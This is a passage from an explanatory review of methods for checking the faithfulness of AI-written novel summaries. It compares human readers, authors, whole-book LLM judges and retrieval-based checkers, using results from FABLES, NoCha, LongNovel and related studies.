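The readers in FABLES judged claims that GPT-4 had extracted from the summaries, so any mistake in the extraction could affect the results. Kim and colleagues checked 100 claims and could trace all of them to the summaries, with nothing added or changed. They also checked whether the claims left out anything from 20 summaries, which had 371 sentences in total. GPT-4 had dropped 14 sentences, of which 12 were generic statements, such as "The narrative unfolds with intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters," and two were minor details. It had also dropped a few parts of sentences, none of them important to the story.

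These results are good, but the printed examples show some subtler losses. In Claude 3 Opus's summary of *Divine Rivals*, the heroine, Iris, becomes a war correspondent to find her brother. In the list of claims, she does so "after not hearing from" him for months. The list omits her motive, so if the summary had got it wrong, the reader would have had no claim to mark as wrong. In GPT-4's summary of the same book, Iris writes letters meant for her brother, which Roman receives and answers anonymously. One of the resulting claims is only that she uses a magical typewriter to send letters to Roman. A strict reader might mark that claim as only partially supported, although the summary explained the letters correctly.

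Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in the order of events, because each claim may be true by itself. In their general comments, readers complained about the chronology of a third of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 62% of Mixtral's. These problems lower the percentage of faithful claims only when a claim states the order.

The percentages also depend on how finely the model splits a summary into claims. Suppose a summary yields 20 claims, one of them false, for a score of 95%. If GPT-4 had split the false claim into three false claims, the same summary would have scored 19 out of 22, or 86%. Each claim also has equal weight, so getting a character's job title wrong lowers the score as much as naming the wrong murderer. Krishna and colleagues also gave their clauses equal weight, and noted that it would be hard to agree on which ones matter more.

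Subbiah and colleagues used whole sentences in *STORYSUMM*, citing earlier evidence that splitting them further brought little benefit. But Zhang and colleagues found unsupported parts in some sentences that people had labelled faithful, the same leniency they had found for whole summaries. Smaller claims are therefore probably worth using if the aim is to catch errors.

### Asking the author

A story's writer also knows it already. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine experienced writers, who supplied 25 short stories they had never published online. This guarded against contamination more thoroughly than choosing new books, since the models could not have seen the stories or any discussion of them. The longest story had just under 10,000 tokens.

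GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarised the stories, though Claude refused two of them. The writers rated each summary from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis of the story's themes. They gave the top rating for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Llama's context window was too short for the longer stories, so it summarised those in chunks.

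A writer took about 5 to 10 minutes to review the summaries of one story. The researchers, who had to read the story first, took 60 to 90 minutes. Each writer received $50 per story for supplying it and rating its three summaries, or about $17 per summary. Annotation in FABLES cost more than twice as much per summary, but it produced about two dozen labels with evidence for each summary instead of four ratings.

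Writers can also recognise errors that depend on what a story only implies. In one story, the narrator says "The cold settled into me", which is meant to convey that the narrator dies on a mountain. One summary said that the narrator decided to stay at the summit. A careful reader might have caught this error, but the writer could be certain of it. However, writers know what they meant to put on the page, and may expect a summary to include things that most readers would not find there. The researchers did not test for this, and nobody else has the writer's knowledge of the story to grade the summaries in the same way.

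Seven of the writers also agreed to highlight errors after giving their ratings, and the results suggest that the ratings were too high. The top rating for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct, yet the writers marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries with that rating. Summaries with the next-best rating had an average of 0.87. This fits what Zhang and colleagues found about overall labels, and it means that probably fewer than 44% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors.

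The method would be hard to extend to novels. Few writers have a finished, unpublished novel they are willing to send to an AI company's servers. Authors could grade summaries of their published books instead, but contamination would again be a problem.

### Human studies of newer models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) is the human study with the most recent models. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on five kinds of source, including long Chinese web novels. For each of 300 samples from the novels, three native Chinese speakers saw the source beside six summaries, one by a human editor and five by the models, without knowing which was which. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

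To rule out contamination, the researchers also paid people to write new summaries for 24 of the samples without using AI. Raters scored these summaries 0.38 points higher than the five models' average for faithfulness and 0.45 higher for informativeness. The models scored 0.08 higher for coherence. The results for the other kinds of source were similar, so people still seem to write more faithful summaries than models do, though not by much.

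Raters agreed well on the faithfulness of the novel summaries, with an alpha of 0.74, but the researchers had selected raters for agreement. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test of how well their ratings matched an expert's, and the researchers later excluded anyone whose ratings differed too much from the other raters'. The researchers also did not recruit people who had already read the novels. Because the raters scored whole summaries, they may have been lenient in the way Zhang and colleagues describe, and their scores can't be converted into a share of false claims to compare with the figures from FABLES.

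Other recent work is more detailed but covers less text. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators examined summaries by GPT-5 and other models sentence by sentence, but the summaries covered only short passages. Deng and colleagues used 16 novels, most from 2025, and had three graduate students check the automatic grading of answers about single passages. Neither study reports a rate of false claims for current models' summaries of whole novels.

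## Can a model that is given the whole book check the claims?

Kim and colleagues paid readers $40 to check each summary, which is too expensive for a developer who wants to grade every new version of a summariser. They therefore also tried whole-source judging, in which a model receives the entire book and labels one claim at a time. The summary's score is the share of claims labelled faithful.

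Karpinska and colleagues used the same procedure for NoCha, the test they built from their collection of novels. The prompt, printed on the NoCha website, instructs the model to answer "true" only if the whole statement is true, and "false" if any part of it is false. The model must first explain its decision in at most one paragraph, because prompts that put the explanation before the answer worked best in trials.

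Whole-source judging costs less than hiring readers, but it is still expensive because the model has to process the book again for every claim. A FABLES summary has about 24 claims and the average book has about 121,000 tokens, so checking one summary takes nearly three million tokens. Kim and colleagues limited their experiment to seven of the shorter books to save money. Karpinska and colleagues spent about $8,000 running commercial models on claims that had cost $3,330 to collect.

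### The circularity

Developers often grade summaries of books to find out how well a model understands long texts. A model judge needs the same understanding. If a summariser confuses two brothers because their names are similar, a judge built on the same model may confuse them too and approve the claim. Kim and colleagues recommend claim checking both as a way to grade book summaries and as a test of long-context models. Both uses make sense, but testing a model requires labels from people who know the book, and using a model to grade summaries is attractive mainly when nobody has such labels.

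One reply is that checking a claim is a narrower task than writing a summary. A summariser has to decide what matters in the whole book and fit it into a page, while a judge only needs the parts of the book that bear on one statement. For example, many people who couldn't write a good summary of *Middlemarch* could say whether Dorothea marries Mr Casaubon.

But a summariser can choose what to write about. It can leave out a confusing subplot and describe the main events, whereas a judge has to label every claim it receives. The judge may also need the whole book to reject a claim, because it has to establish that no passage supports it. It isn't obvious which task is harder, so we need experiments to find out.

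### The FABLES experiment

Kim and colleagues tested judges on 723 claims from the seven books, 654 of which readers had labelled faithful and 69 unfaithful. They left out claims readers had marked as partly supported or impossible to verify, because those labels are more subjective. Leaving them out made the test easier, since partly supported claims had outnumbered unfaithful ones for all five summarisers.

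Claude 3 Opus was the best judge, with an F1 of 0.955 for faithful claims and 0.582 for unfaithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo, the other judge that received the whole book, scored 0.932 and 0.386. Only the scores for unfaithful claims are informative, because a judge that labelled every claim faithful would get nearly the same F1 for faithful claims as Claude 3 Opus. It would be right on 654 of 723 claims (90.5%), and its F1 would be 2 × 0.905 × 1 ÷ 1.905 ≈ 0.950, which is higher than GPT-4 Turbo's.

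If each claim received one of the two labels, only one set of whole numbers fits each judge's pair of F1 scores, so the counts behind the scores can be worked out.

| Judge | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 654) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 41 | 31 | 91.8% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, whole book | 28 | 48 | 87.7% | 67% |
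| GPT-4 Turbo, no book | 55 | 534 | 24.2% | 49% |
| Always "faithful" | 0 | 0 | 90.5% | 50% |

Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and missed 28. It also wrongly flagged 31 faithful claims. Kim and colleagues concluded that it was too unreliable to replace readers, which seems right. It could still save time for an editor, who would find those 41 errors by checking the 72 flagged claims instead of all 723.

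Both judges had an F1 of zero for identifying unfaithful claims in Claude 3 Opus's own summaries. Kim and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because those summaries contained so few unfaithful claims. Tests of newer summarisers will have the same problem, since the fewer errors a summariser makes, the more claims readers have to label to find enough errors to test a judge.

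### How NoCha works

Karpinska and colleagues avoided lopsided data by collecting claims in pairs. They asked people who had read a novel to write a true claim about it, then a false one about the same event or character. In about 30% of the pairs, a model wrote one of the two claims. The set has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, 63 from 2023 or 2024 and four classics.

The NoCha website gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, the character Nusis cannot work out what type of portal a key opens, despite her skills, while in the false claim she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for a poison. A judge that understands this should be able to label both claims correctly.

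A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both claims correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). A model that always answers "true" would be right on half of the claims but score zero. The rule also gives less credit for lucky answers, because a model that is right about one claim for a bad reason will often be wrong about the other.

The task is easy for people who know the books, since new readers agreed with 148 of 152 labels. If those claims formed 76 pairs and each disagreement fell in a different pair, the readers would still have got 72 pairs right, or about 95%.

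### What the 2024 models scored

These are the results for the six commercial models. The last column is the share of correct labels that came with a wrong explanation.

| Model | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 49.4% | 82.2% | 64.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.1% | 59.7% | 83.7% | 28.3% |
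| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.0% | 55.3% | 83.5% | not examined |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 57.2% | 78.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.2% | 51.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% |

Karpinska and colleagues also tested five open-weight models, and none did better than chance. The models did not all label the same pairs, because some books were too long for some of them and the Gemini models rejected others. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models labelled, GPT-4o still scored highest, at 58.2%.

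GPT-4o got both claims right in 344 of its 617 pairs. The totals for true and false claims imply that it got both wrong in only 15. In the other 258, it gave the same answer to two contradictory claims, calling both true in 134 pairs and both false in 124. If its errors had usually come from a consistent misreading of the plot, it would have got both claims wrong much more often.

This suggests a way to spot some unreliable labels without knowing the book. Someone can write an opposite for each claim in a summary and ask the judge about both. If the judge gives both the same answer, a person should check the claim. For GPT-4o on NoCha, this would have flagged 258 of the 273 failed pairs. Writing good opposites takes work, though, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

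Some models also tended towards one answer. Claude 3 Opus accepted 35% of the false claims, so it would miss many errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 45% of the true ones, which would leave an editor checking many false alarms. If a developer replaced Opus with Sonnet as the judge, every summariser's score could fall even if the summaries had not changed.

Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for correctly labelled claims about seven books they knew. One false claim about Nora Roberts's novel *Inheritance* describes Owen as Trey's cousin, but he is Sonya's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly labelled the claim false, but for the wrong reason. Its explanation repeated the error about Owen's cousin and wrongly denied that he tries to solve the novel's mystery. An editor who trusted this explanation would delete a correct statement and keep the wrong one. The explanations are therefore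 less reliable than the labels, and a test that counts only labels overstates how much a judge has understood.

A later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did better. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that this early reasoning model led on NoCha with 67.4%. It still failed on about a third of the pairs.

### Was checking easier than writing?

Some evidence suggests that narrow questions are easier for the judge. Karpinska and colleagues traced the evidence for some of the NoCha pairs. Among these, the commercial models were right on 59.8% of the pairs that one or two sentences could settle, 47.6% of those that needed a longer passage, and 41.6% of those that needed the whole book. *NovelHopQA* (2025) found a similar pattern when it tested seven models on questions about long stretches of novels. Doubling the text from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered most models' scores by only 4 to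 6 points on questions with one step of reasoning. Going from one step to four typically lowered scores by 14 to 17 points, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 dropped less.

But the rest of a book can affect a model's accuracy even when a claim concerns only a small part of it. Karpinska and colleagues used four collections of short stories, averaging about 129,000 tokens, and had models check the same claims about one story with either that story alone or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus got up to 44.5 percentage points fewer pairs right with the whole collection. Accuracy fell less for the other Claude and GPT models, and the Gemini models were fairly robust. No model did very well even with the single story, so length was only part of the difficulty.

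Doing well on simpler tests doesn't guarantee that a model can check claims well either. GPT-4 Turbo had found every hidden sentence in a standard test with 128,000 tokens of text, but it got only 40.2% of the NoCha pairs right.

A judge can check other claims only by taking account of the whole book. One such claim in FABLES was that a novel's narrative is non-linear and full of flashbacks. *Oolong* (2025) tested how well recent models combine information from across a long input, and found that their performance dropped significantly as inputs grew towards 512,000 tokens.

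Readers rated 91% of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries as faithful, but as a judge the same model caught only 59% of the unfaithful claims in FABLES and 65% of the false ones in NoCha. Pham and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write true and false claims from the full text of classic novels. They checked 52 of these claims and found that six misrepresented the book or belonged to an invalid pair. The same model judged only about 40% of NoCha's pairs correctly. Pham and colleagues did not ask it to check its own claims against the books, because they considered checking much harder than writing.

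These comparisons are rough, because NoCha uses claims written to be difficult, while a summariser can stick to prominent events. Still, they count against the reply, because a narrower task was often no easier for the models of 2024.

The circularity matters less when the judge is much stronger than the summariser. In FABLES, Claude 3 Opus detected unfaithful claims by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, the two weakest summarisers, with an F1 of about 0.62 to 0.65. No stronger model exists to judge the best summarisers, so their developers need human labels most.

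### LongNovel and newer judges

*LongNovel* (August 2026) tested more recent judges on a somewhat different task. Each judge received a stretch of a novel and a whole summary of it, and scored the summary's consistency from 0 to 5. A score below 3 meant the judge had found the summary to contain errors. The source texts were about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens long, and half of the 600 test summaries had errors.

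The researchers built the texts by joining consecutive chapters, taken from Chinese novels and from the English classics in BookSum. People had summarised every chapter. For the summaries without errors, the researchers mostly combined these chapter summaries and had Gemini 3 Pro shorten them. They obtained the faulty ones in two ways:

- For real errors, they had GPT-4o and two open-weight models summarise the text. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored each summary and gave their reasons, and Gemini 3 Flash then made the final decision.
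- For injected errors, a program picked out names, organisations and numbers from a human summary. A model then rewrote the summary with up to three types of error, such as a changed number or a reversed cause and effect.

The first method is circular again, because models decided which summaries had errors. If the panel overlooked an error that the tested judges also overlook, the judges would get credit for missing it. At the longest length, the panel identified 30 of the 50 faulty summaries, and the other 20 had injected errors. Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 test summaries and had an agreement of 0.902 on whether each had an error. However, they compared each faulty summary with a faithful version, which makes errors much easier to notice.

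The table shows each judge's balanced accuracy, with the 95% confidence interval for the longest texts.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 | Interval at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
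| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.76 |

The intervals are wide because there were only 100 summaries at this length. DeepSeek-v4-flash is probably a better judge than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its lead over GPT-5.2-chat could be chance. Most judges did worse as texts got longer, which *LongNovel* describes as a general decline, but DeepSeek-v4-flash scored slightly higher on the longest texts than on the shortest. That increase is too small to mean much, since each length had different summaries, but it does suggest that at least one judge can now handle 100,000 tokens.

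Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. At the longest length, DeepSeek-v3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 67%, but DeepSeek-v3 accepted 49 of the 50 faithful summaries and rejected only 18 of the 50 faulty ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 33 faithful summaries and rejected 34 faulty ones. DeepSeek-v4-flash was more accurate overall, accepting 42 faithful summaries and rejecting 41 faulty ones, but it still accepted nine summaries with errors. Rejecting a faulty summary counted as correct even if the judge objected to the wrong sentence.

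### How the judges failed

*LongNovel* gives an example of DeepSeek-v4-flash misreading a fairly short text. In a historical novel, the Chinese emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion, while another 70,000 have gone to fight elsewhere. In the summary, he leads the 70,000. The judge gave the summary the top score and reported no errors. Both numbers are in the text, so searching for the number alone would not have exposed the mistake.

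Judges also rejected faithful summaries. Some treated a paraphrase as a change of meaning, or rejected a summary for leaving out a minor detail. Others did not recognise a general statement as a fair description of a series of actions or conversations. GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, wrote that a summary of *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* had changed "striking Alec with her glove" to exactly the same phrase. In other cases, a judge identified an error and then concluded that there was none.

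The smallest models sometimes stopped doing the task. At the two longest lengths, Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself endlessly or wrote a new summary instead of a judgment. The researchers counted such answers as wrong, so it scored zero.

Judges usually did better when the prompt put the summary after the novel rather than before it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, putting the summary first lowered balanced accuracy at 64,000 tokens from 0.68 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had a less predictable effect. At 100,000 tokens, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.67 to 0.75 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.67 to 0.61. A majority vote of three models did no better than DeepSeek-v4-flash alone.

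Training helped much more. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.48 at 100,000 tokens before training on LongNovel's examples and 0.76 afterwards, about the same as GPT-5.2-chat. However, the training and test examples came from the same method, so the model may partly have learned to recognise that method.

Results from Pham and colleagues support this suspicion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on claims that models had written from chapter outlines. Its accuracy on similar pairs about other books rose from 27.9% to 76.0%, but on NoCha's pairs it rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%. They think this is because human readers ask about details that such outlines often leave out. The figures in LongNovel may likewise overestimate how well a trained judge would do on errors from other summarisers.

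### Does the judge read or remember?

A judge can also label a claim correctly by recalling the book from its training data. This doesn't matter if you only want the right answer about *Jane Eyre*, but it makes the judge's accuracy on famous books a poor guide to its accuracy on a new novel or a confidential report.

The most direct check is to ask the model about the same claims without giving it the book. Kim and colleagues did this with GPT-4 Turbo, whose F1 fell to 0.305 for faithful claims and 0.167 for unfaithful ones. By the counts worked out earlier, the model rejected 82% of the faithful claims and 80% of the unfaithful ones, so it could not tell them apart. This is good evidence that its better results with the book came from reading it. They did not run the check with Claude 3 Opus, the judge with the best scores.

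*SagaScale* (2026), a set of questions about full-length novels, used a similar control. OpenAI's o1 answered 11.7% of the questions correctly from memory. With the full text it answered 51.7% correctly, counting only questions whose book fit in its context window. Here too, most of the correct answers seem to have come from the text.

For famous books, summaries written from memory can do better than summaries written from the full text, as Gemini's did for *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*. When GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries, Fu and colleagues got the opposite result for these two works. For *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory did better in most combinations of writer and judge, and for *The Count of Monte Cristo* they won by a wide margin in some.

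The models may have drawn on memory even when they summarised from the full text. Fu and colleagues left out the title and author and told the models not to use prior knowledge, but a model could easily recognise *Hamlet* from its text and use what it already knew despite the instruction. The results also depended on the judge, since GPT-4.1 was more favourable to summaries from memory than Gemini was. The study did not test claim checking, but a model that can write a full summary of a book from memory can presumably also check many claims about it from memory.

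*LongNovel* has this weakness because nearly half of its longest texts come from English classics and all the methods it compares give the judge the source. Some of DeepSeek-v4-flash's 0.83 could therefore reflect memory. But seeing a book in training does not always help. Pham and colleagues used well-known novels such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and found no sign that earlier exposure had affected the untrained models' scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored only slightly above chance on their claims, even when given the book, though larger models may remember more.

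General knowledge can help a model check claims even about an unfamiliar book. The commercial models in NoCha were right on 56.4% of pairs about historical fiction, 46.8% about contemporary fiction and 38.8% about speculative fiction, which includes fantasy. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can rely more on what they already know when a story takes place in the real world. Length does not fully explain the pattern, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. A judge that does well on realistic novels may therefore do worse on one set in an invented world.

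### The models nobody has tested

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which belong to the Claude Fable, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families. The newest judges with published scores on summaries of this length are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2-chat and DeepSeek-v4-flash, and those scores are for whole summaries, not single claims. Newer models may well be much better at checking single claims, but the size of any improvement can't be estimated from the old results. Running NoCha or FABLES again would not settle this, since newer models may have been trained on the books they use, which date from 2023 and 2024.

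Someone who wants to use a current model as a judge could test it on a small set of claim pairs modelled on NoCha, using books published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Karpinska and colleagues paid $3 to $5 per pair, so 100 pairs would cost $300 to $500, plus the cost of running the model. If the judge got 80 of the 100 right, the margin of error would be about 8 points. Testing the judge on the same claims without the book would show how much it already knew or could guess.

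## Does it help to check claims against selected passages?

Kim and colleagues checked 723 claims against whole books, spending about $720 with GPT-4 Turbo (roughly $1.00 per claim) and $1,070 with Claude 3 Opus (roughly $1.50 per claim). Human readers had cost about $1.65 per claim. A program that first picks out a few relevant passages would make checking much cheaper and remove irrelevant text that can cause a judge to make errors. But the program has to choose the passages before anyone knows whether the claim is true.

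### Scoring pairs of sentences

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Researchers have trained models to estimate the probability of entailment, mostly on pairs of single sentences, and these models do badly on long texts. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary. Given both full texts at once, the model estimated a 0.91 probability that the article entailed the summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's last sentence.

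They had the model score every sentence of the article against every sentence of the summary instead:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best match | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

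The summary's score is the average of the best matches, (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67. Without the third sentence, the score would be 0.985. On six collections of news summaries, this method had a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. A trained version that uses all the scores in each column, not just the highest, reached 74.4%.

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore as following the same steps with larger pieces of the source, about 350 tokens each. The larger pieces should help with summary sentences that merge facts from neighbouring source sentences. Laban and colleagues had named such summary sentences as a possible weakness of comparing sentence pairs.

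Scoring a claim by its best match in the source is riskier for a novel than for a news article. Suppose the model wrongly gives a high score to one unrelated sentence in a thousand. In an article of 33 sentences, an unsupported claim has about a 3% chance of a false match (1 − 0.999³³). In a novel of average length, which has about 6,600 sentences at 15 words each, the chance is over 99%. Real errors are not independent, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the risk grows with the length of the source. Averaging the scores of a summary's sentences also hides errors in longer summaries. If 19 sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is still 0.93.

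### A small checker that combines sentences

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes small models trained to check claims against documents. GPT-4 wrote much of the training data. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a short document containing all these sentences. It also wrote versions with one sentence missing, so that the document no longer supported the claim. A model trained on these examples has to learn to combine information from different sentences.

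The best version has 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On ten datasets of human-labeled claims, it was as accurate as GPT-4 at one four-hundredth of the cost.

However, MiniCheck assumes that one document is enough to support any true claim. If there are several, it checks the claim against each and keeps the best result. Its designers found no need to combine documents in any of their collections, which included news, interviews and Wikipedia paragraphs. The documents in the synthetic training data averaged under 200 words. *LongNovel* also tested a larger version, MiniCheck-7B, and reports a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at 16,000 tokens and 0.31 at 100,000. These results are poor, but the texts were far longer than those MiniCheck was meant for.

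### Where the evidence for a motive gets lost

The usual search baseline in retrieve-then-verify is BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight.

The claim "Darcy pays Wickham to marry Lydia for Elizabeth's sake" is true, but the evidence for it is spread across *Pride and Prejudice*. In chapter 52, a letter from Elizabeth's aunt describes the payments. She writes that Darcy told the family he felt responsible because he had not exposed Wickham earlier, and she only hints that he has another reason. In chapter 58, he tells Elizabeth, "I thought only of you."

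- SummaC compares the claim with one sentence at a time. Darcy's confession mentions neither the money nor the marriage, and the sentences about the payments don't give his real motive. The best score would probably be low, so a true claim would look unsupported.
- AlignScore and MiniCheck can combine sentences within the letter, but the confession is in a different piece of text. Both methods keep the best single piece and never put the two together.
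- BM25 would probably rank the letter highly because it names Darcy, Wickham and Lydia. The confession is harder to find because Darcy says "I" and "you". If the judge receives only the letter, it has a stated motive that seems to contradict the claim.

The letter could also mislead a judge into accepting a false claim, such as "Darcy acts only out of guilt." Kim and colleagues noticed the same problem with names in their data, where claims refer to people by name but the relevant passages often use pronouns.

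Having the whole book doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. One true claim in NoCha is that a publisher named Wyatt apologises to the narrator because he believes a certain author gave him a bad review. The novel only implies this, and later reveals that someone else was behind the review. GPT-4o had the full text but labelled the claim false, partly because of the later revelation, even though the claim is only about what Wyatt believed at the time.

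### What happened in FABLES

Kim and colleagues split the books into passages of up to 256 tokens and gave GPT-4 Turbo the five that BM25 ranked highest for each claim. These five passages totaled about 1,100 tokens, roughly 1% of an average book. They also tried the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence. The counts below are calculated from the paper's F1 scores in the same way as those for the whole-book judges.

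| Text given to GPT-4 Turbo | F1, unfaithful claims | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims wrongly flagged (of 654) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| Five passages found by BM25 | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| Readers' quotations | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
| Whole book | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |

The model caught more unfaithful claims with five passages than with the whole book, but its F1 was lower because it also rejected a third of the faithful claims. It seems to have treated missing evidence as a sign that a claim was false. An editor would have had to look through 260 flagged claims to find 41 errors.

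The readers' quotations scored barely higher on F1 than BM25 passages, even though the readers knew the books. Kim and colleagues found that the quotations often lacked context that someone new to the book would need. Better search alone would therefore not solve the problem if the passages stayed this short. Longer BM25 passages improved the results, but checking claims against them was still worse at identifying unfaithful claims than using the best judge with the whole book.

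### What happened in NoCha

Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o more text, in passages that averaged 285 words. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Pairs right | True claims right | False claims right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 passages | 28.2% | 33.7% | 90.0% |
| 25 passages | 44.1% | 57.5% | 81.7% |
| 50 passages | 49.7% | 65.7% | 79.6% |
| Whole book | 55.8% | 77.5% | 75.9% |

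When given five passages, GPT-4o called both claims false in 619 of the 1,001 pairs. Giving it more passages mainly helped it recognise true claims, but its accuracy on false claims fell slightly.

The whole-book result covers fewer pairs than the others. On the roughly 350 pairs that all the commercial models could process, GPT-4o got 51.0% right with 50 passages and 58.2% with the whole book. This is a fairly small loss, given that 50 passages averaged only 17% of a book. GPT-4o with 50 passages also did slightly better than Claude 3 Opus with the whole book, which suggests that a stronger model with part of the text can match a weaker one with all of it.

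How much search helps depends on how widely the evidence is spread. The table covers the 121 pairs for which annotators had traced it.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Right with 5 passages | With 25 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

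Search worked best where one or two sentences were enough to check a pair, but there were only 15 such pairs, so each one changes the percentage by almost seven points. For pairs that needed the whole book, GPT-4o was close to chance with five passages and still well below 50% with fifty. Karpinska and colleagues partly blame the order of the passages, since the program sorted them by relevance rather than by their place in the story.

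### How small errors accumulate

A checker that is right about most segments of a summary can still often be wrong about the whole summary. If a summary counts as faithful only when every segment passes, the chance of wrongly rejecting a faithful summary grows with its length. A wholly faithful summary of *n* segments passes with probability *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that the checker passes a good segment and errors are independent. With 20 segments and a pass rate of 98%, this is 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67, so the checker would reject about a third of faithful summaries. To accept 95% of them, it would have to pass 99.7% of good segments.

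False alarms can also make the checker look better on faulty summaries. Suppose one of the 20 segments is false and the checker catches it 60% of the time. It will reject the summary about 73% of the time (1 − 0.40 × 0.98¹⁹), because it sometimes flags a good segment when it misses the bad one. A test that scores only the final verdict counts those rejections as correct too.

FABLES reports figures much worse than 98%. When GPT-4 Turbo checked claims against passages retrieved with BM25, it accepted 67% of the faithful ones. At that rate, a faithful summary of 24 claims would have every claim accepted about once in 18,000 attempts. Scoring the summary by its share of accepted claims avoids failing it for a single rejection, but it would still score only about 67%.

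LongNovel tested a more elaborate method that also required every segment to pass:

1. A program splits the source into blocks of 3,500 characters and the summary into segments of about 75 characters, keeping sentences whole.
2. An embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, finds the source blocks most similar to each segment. The program chooses one that keeps the segments in story order.
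3. The judge checks the segment against a wide window around that block. At the two lengths tested, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, the judge received on average more than half of the source.
4. If the segment fails, the judge checks it again with the whole source. A second failure makes the whole summary count as faulty.

These are the balanced accuracies:

| Judge | 64,000 tokens, whole source | 64,000 tokens, windows | 100,000 tokens, whole source | 100,000 tokens, windows |
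|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the windows, DeepSeek-v3 fell to chance level. GPT-5.2-chat improved slightly, by two summaries out of 100 at one length and one out of 100 at the other, which could easily be luck. LongNovel attributes DeepSeek-v3's decline to accumulated error. This is plausible, because the model did better with larger summary segments, which required fewer decisions. GPT-5.2-chat did best with medium-sized segments of 75 to 100 characters.

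The second check, against the whole source, can correct a false alarm but not a missed error, because a segment that passes is never checked again. Like checking claims one at a time, the method may also miss errors in the order of events when the events are in different segments.

### Combining the pieces before deciding

Accumulated error is less of a problem if a detector combines information from all the pieces and makes a single decision. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) describes one for book chapters. The detector cuts the chapter and its summary into chunks, and BERT, a small language model limited to 512 tokens at a time, turns each chunk into a list of numbers. Another layer learns which chunks matter and combines them into one representation, which the detector uses to decide whether the summary contains a hallucination. Unlike a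 method that keeps only the best match, it can in principle use evidence from two distant chunks, but it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

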